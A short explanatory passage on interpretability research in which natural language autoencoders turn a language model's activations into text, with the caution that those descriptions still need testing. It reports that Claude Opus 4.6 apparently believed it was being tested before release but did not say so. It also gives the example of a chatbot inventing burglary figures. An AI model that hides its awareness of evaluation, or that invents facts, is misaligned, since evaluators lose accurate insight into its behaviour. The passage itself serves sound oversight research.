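Tools that only partly explain a model can still suggest what to test. According to Lindsey, translating activations into ordinary language is proving easier than giving a full account, but it is not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. When they checked Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases where it appeared to believe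 that it was being tested but didn't say so. The training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so a description still needs to be tested. For example, if the description is "the listener does not know the burglary figures" just before a chatbot invents those figures, researchers can alter that part of the activation and see whether the chatbot still invents them.
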